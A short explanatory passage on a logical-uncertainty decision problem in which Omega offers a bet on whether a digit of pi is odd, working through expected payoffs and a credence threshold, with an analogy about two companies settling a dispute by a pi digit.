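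The agent also needs to know how Omega chose the digit. If Omega makes 1,000 offers about randomly chosen digits, an agent that always pays can expect to gain about $5 million in total. If Omega makes those offers only about digits it knows to be even, the same agent loses $100,000. The policy of always paying is worthwhile if the agent's credence that the digit is odd is above 100/10,100, or about 1%, according to the threshold formula with a cost of $100 and a benefit of $10,000.

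A more ordinary version of the problem arises when two companies want to settle a dispute by a digit of pi, because whichever can compute the digit first will sign only if it wins. They should sign a binding agreement before anyone knows which digit will count and then pick its position at random, although tossing a real coin would be simpler.
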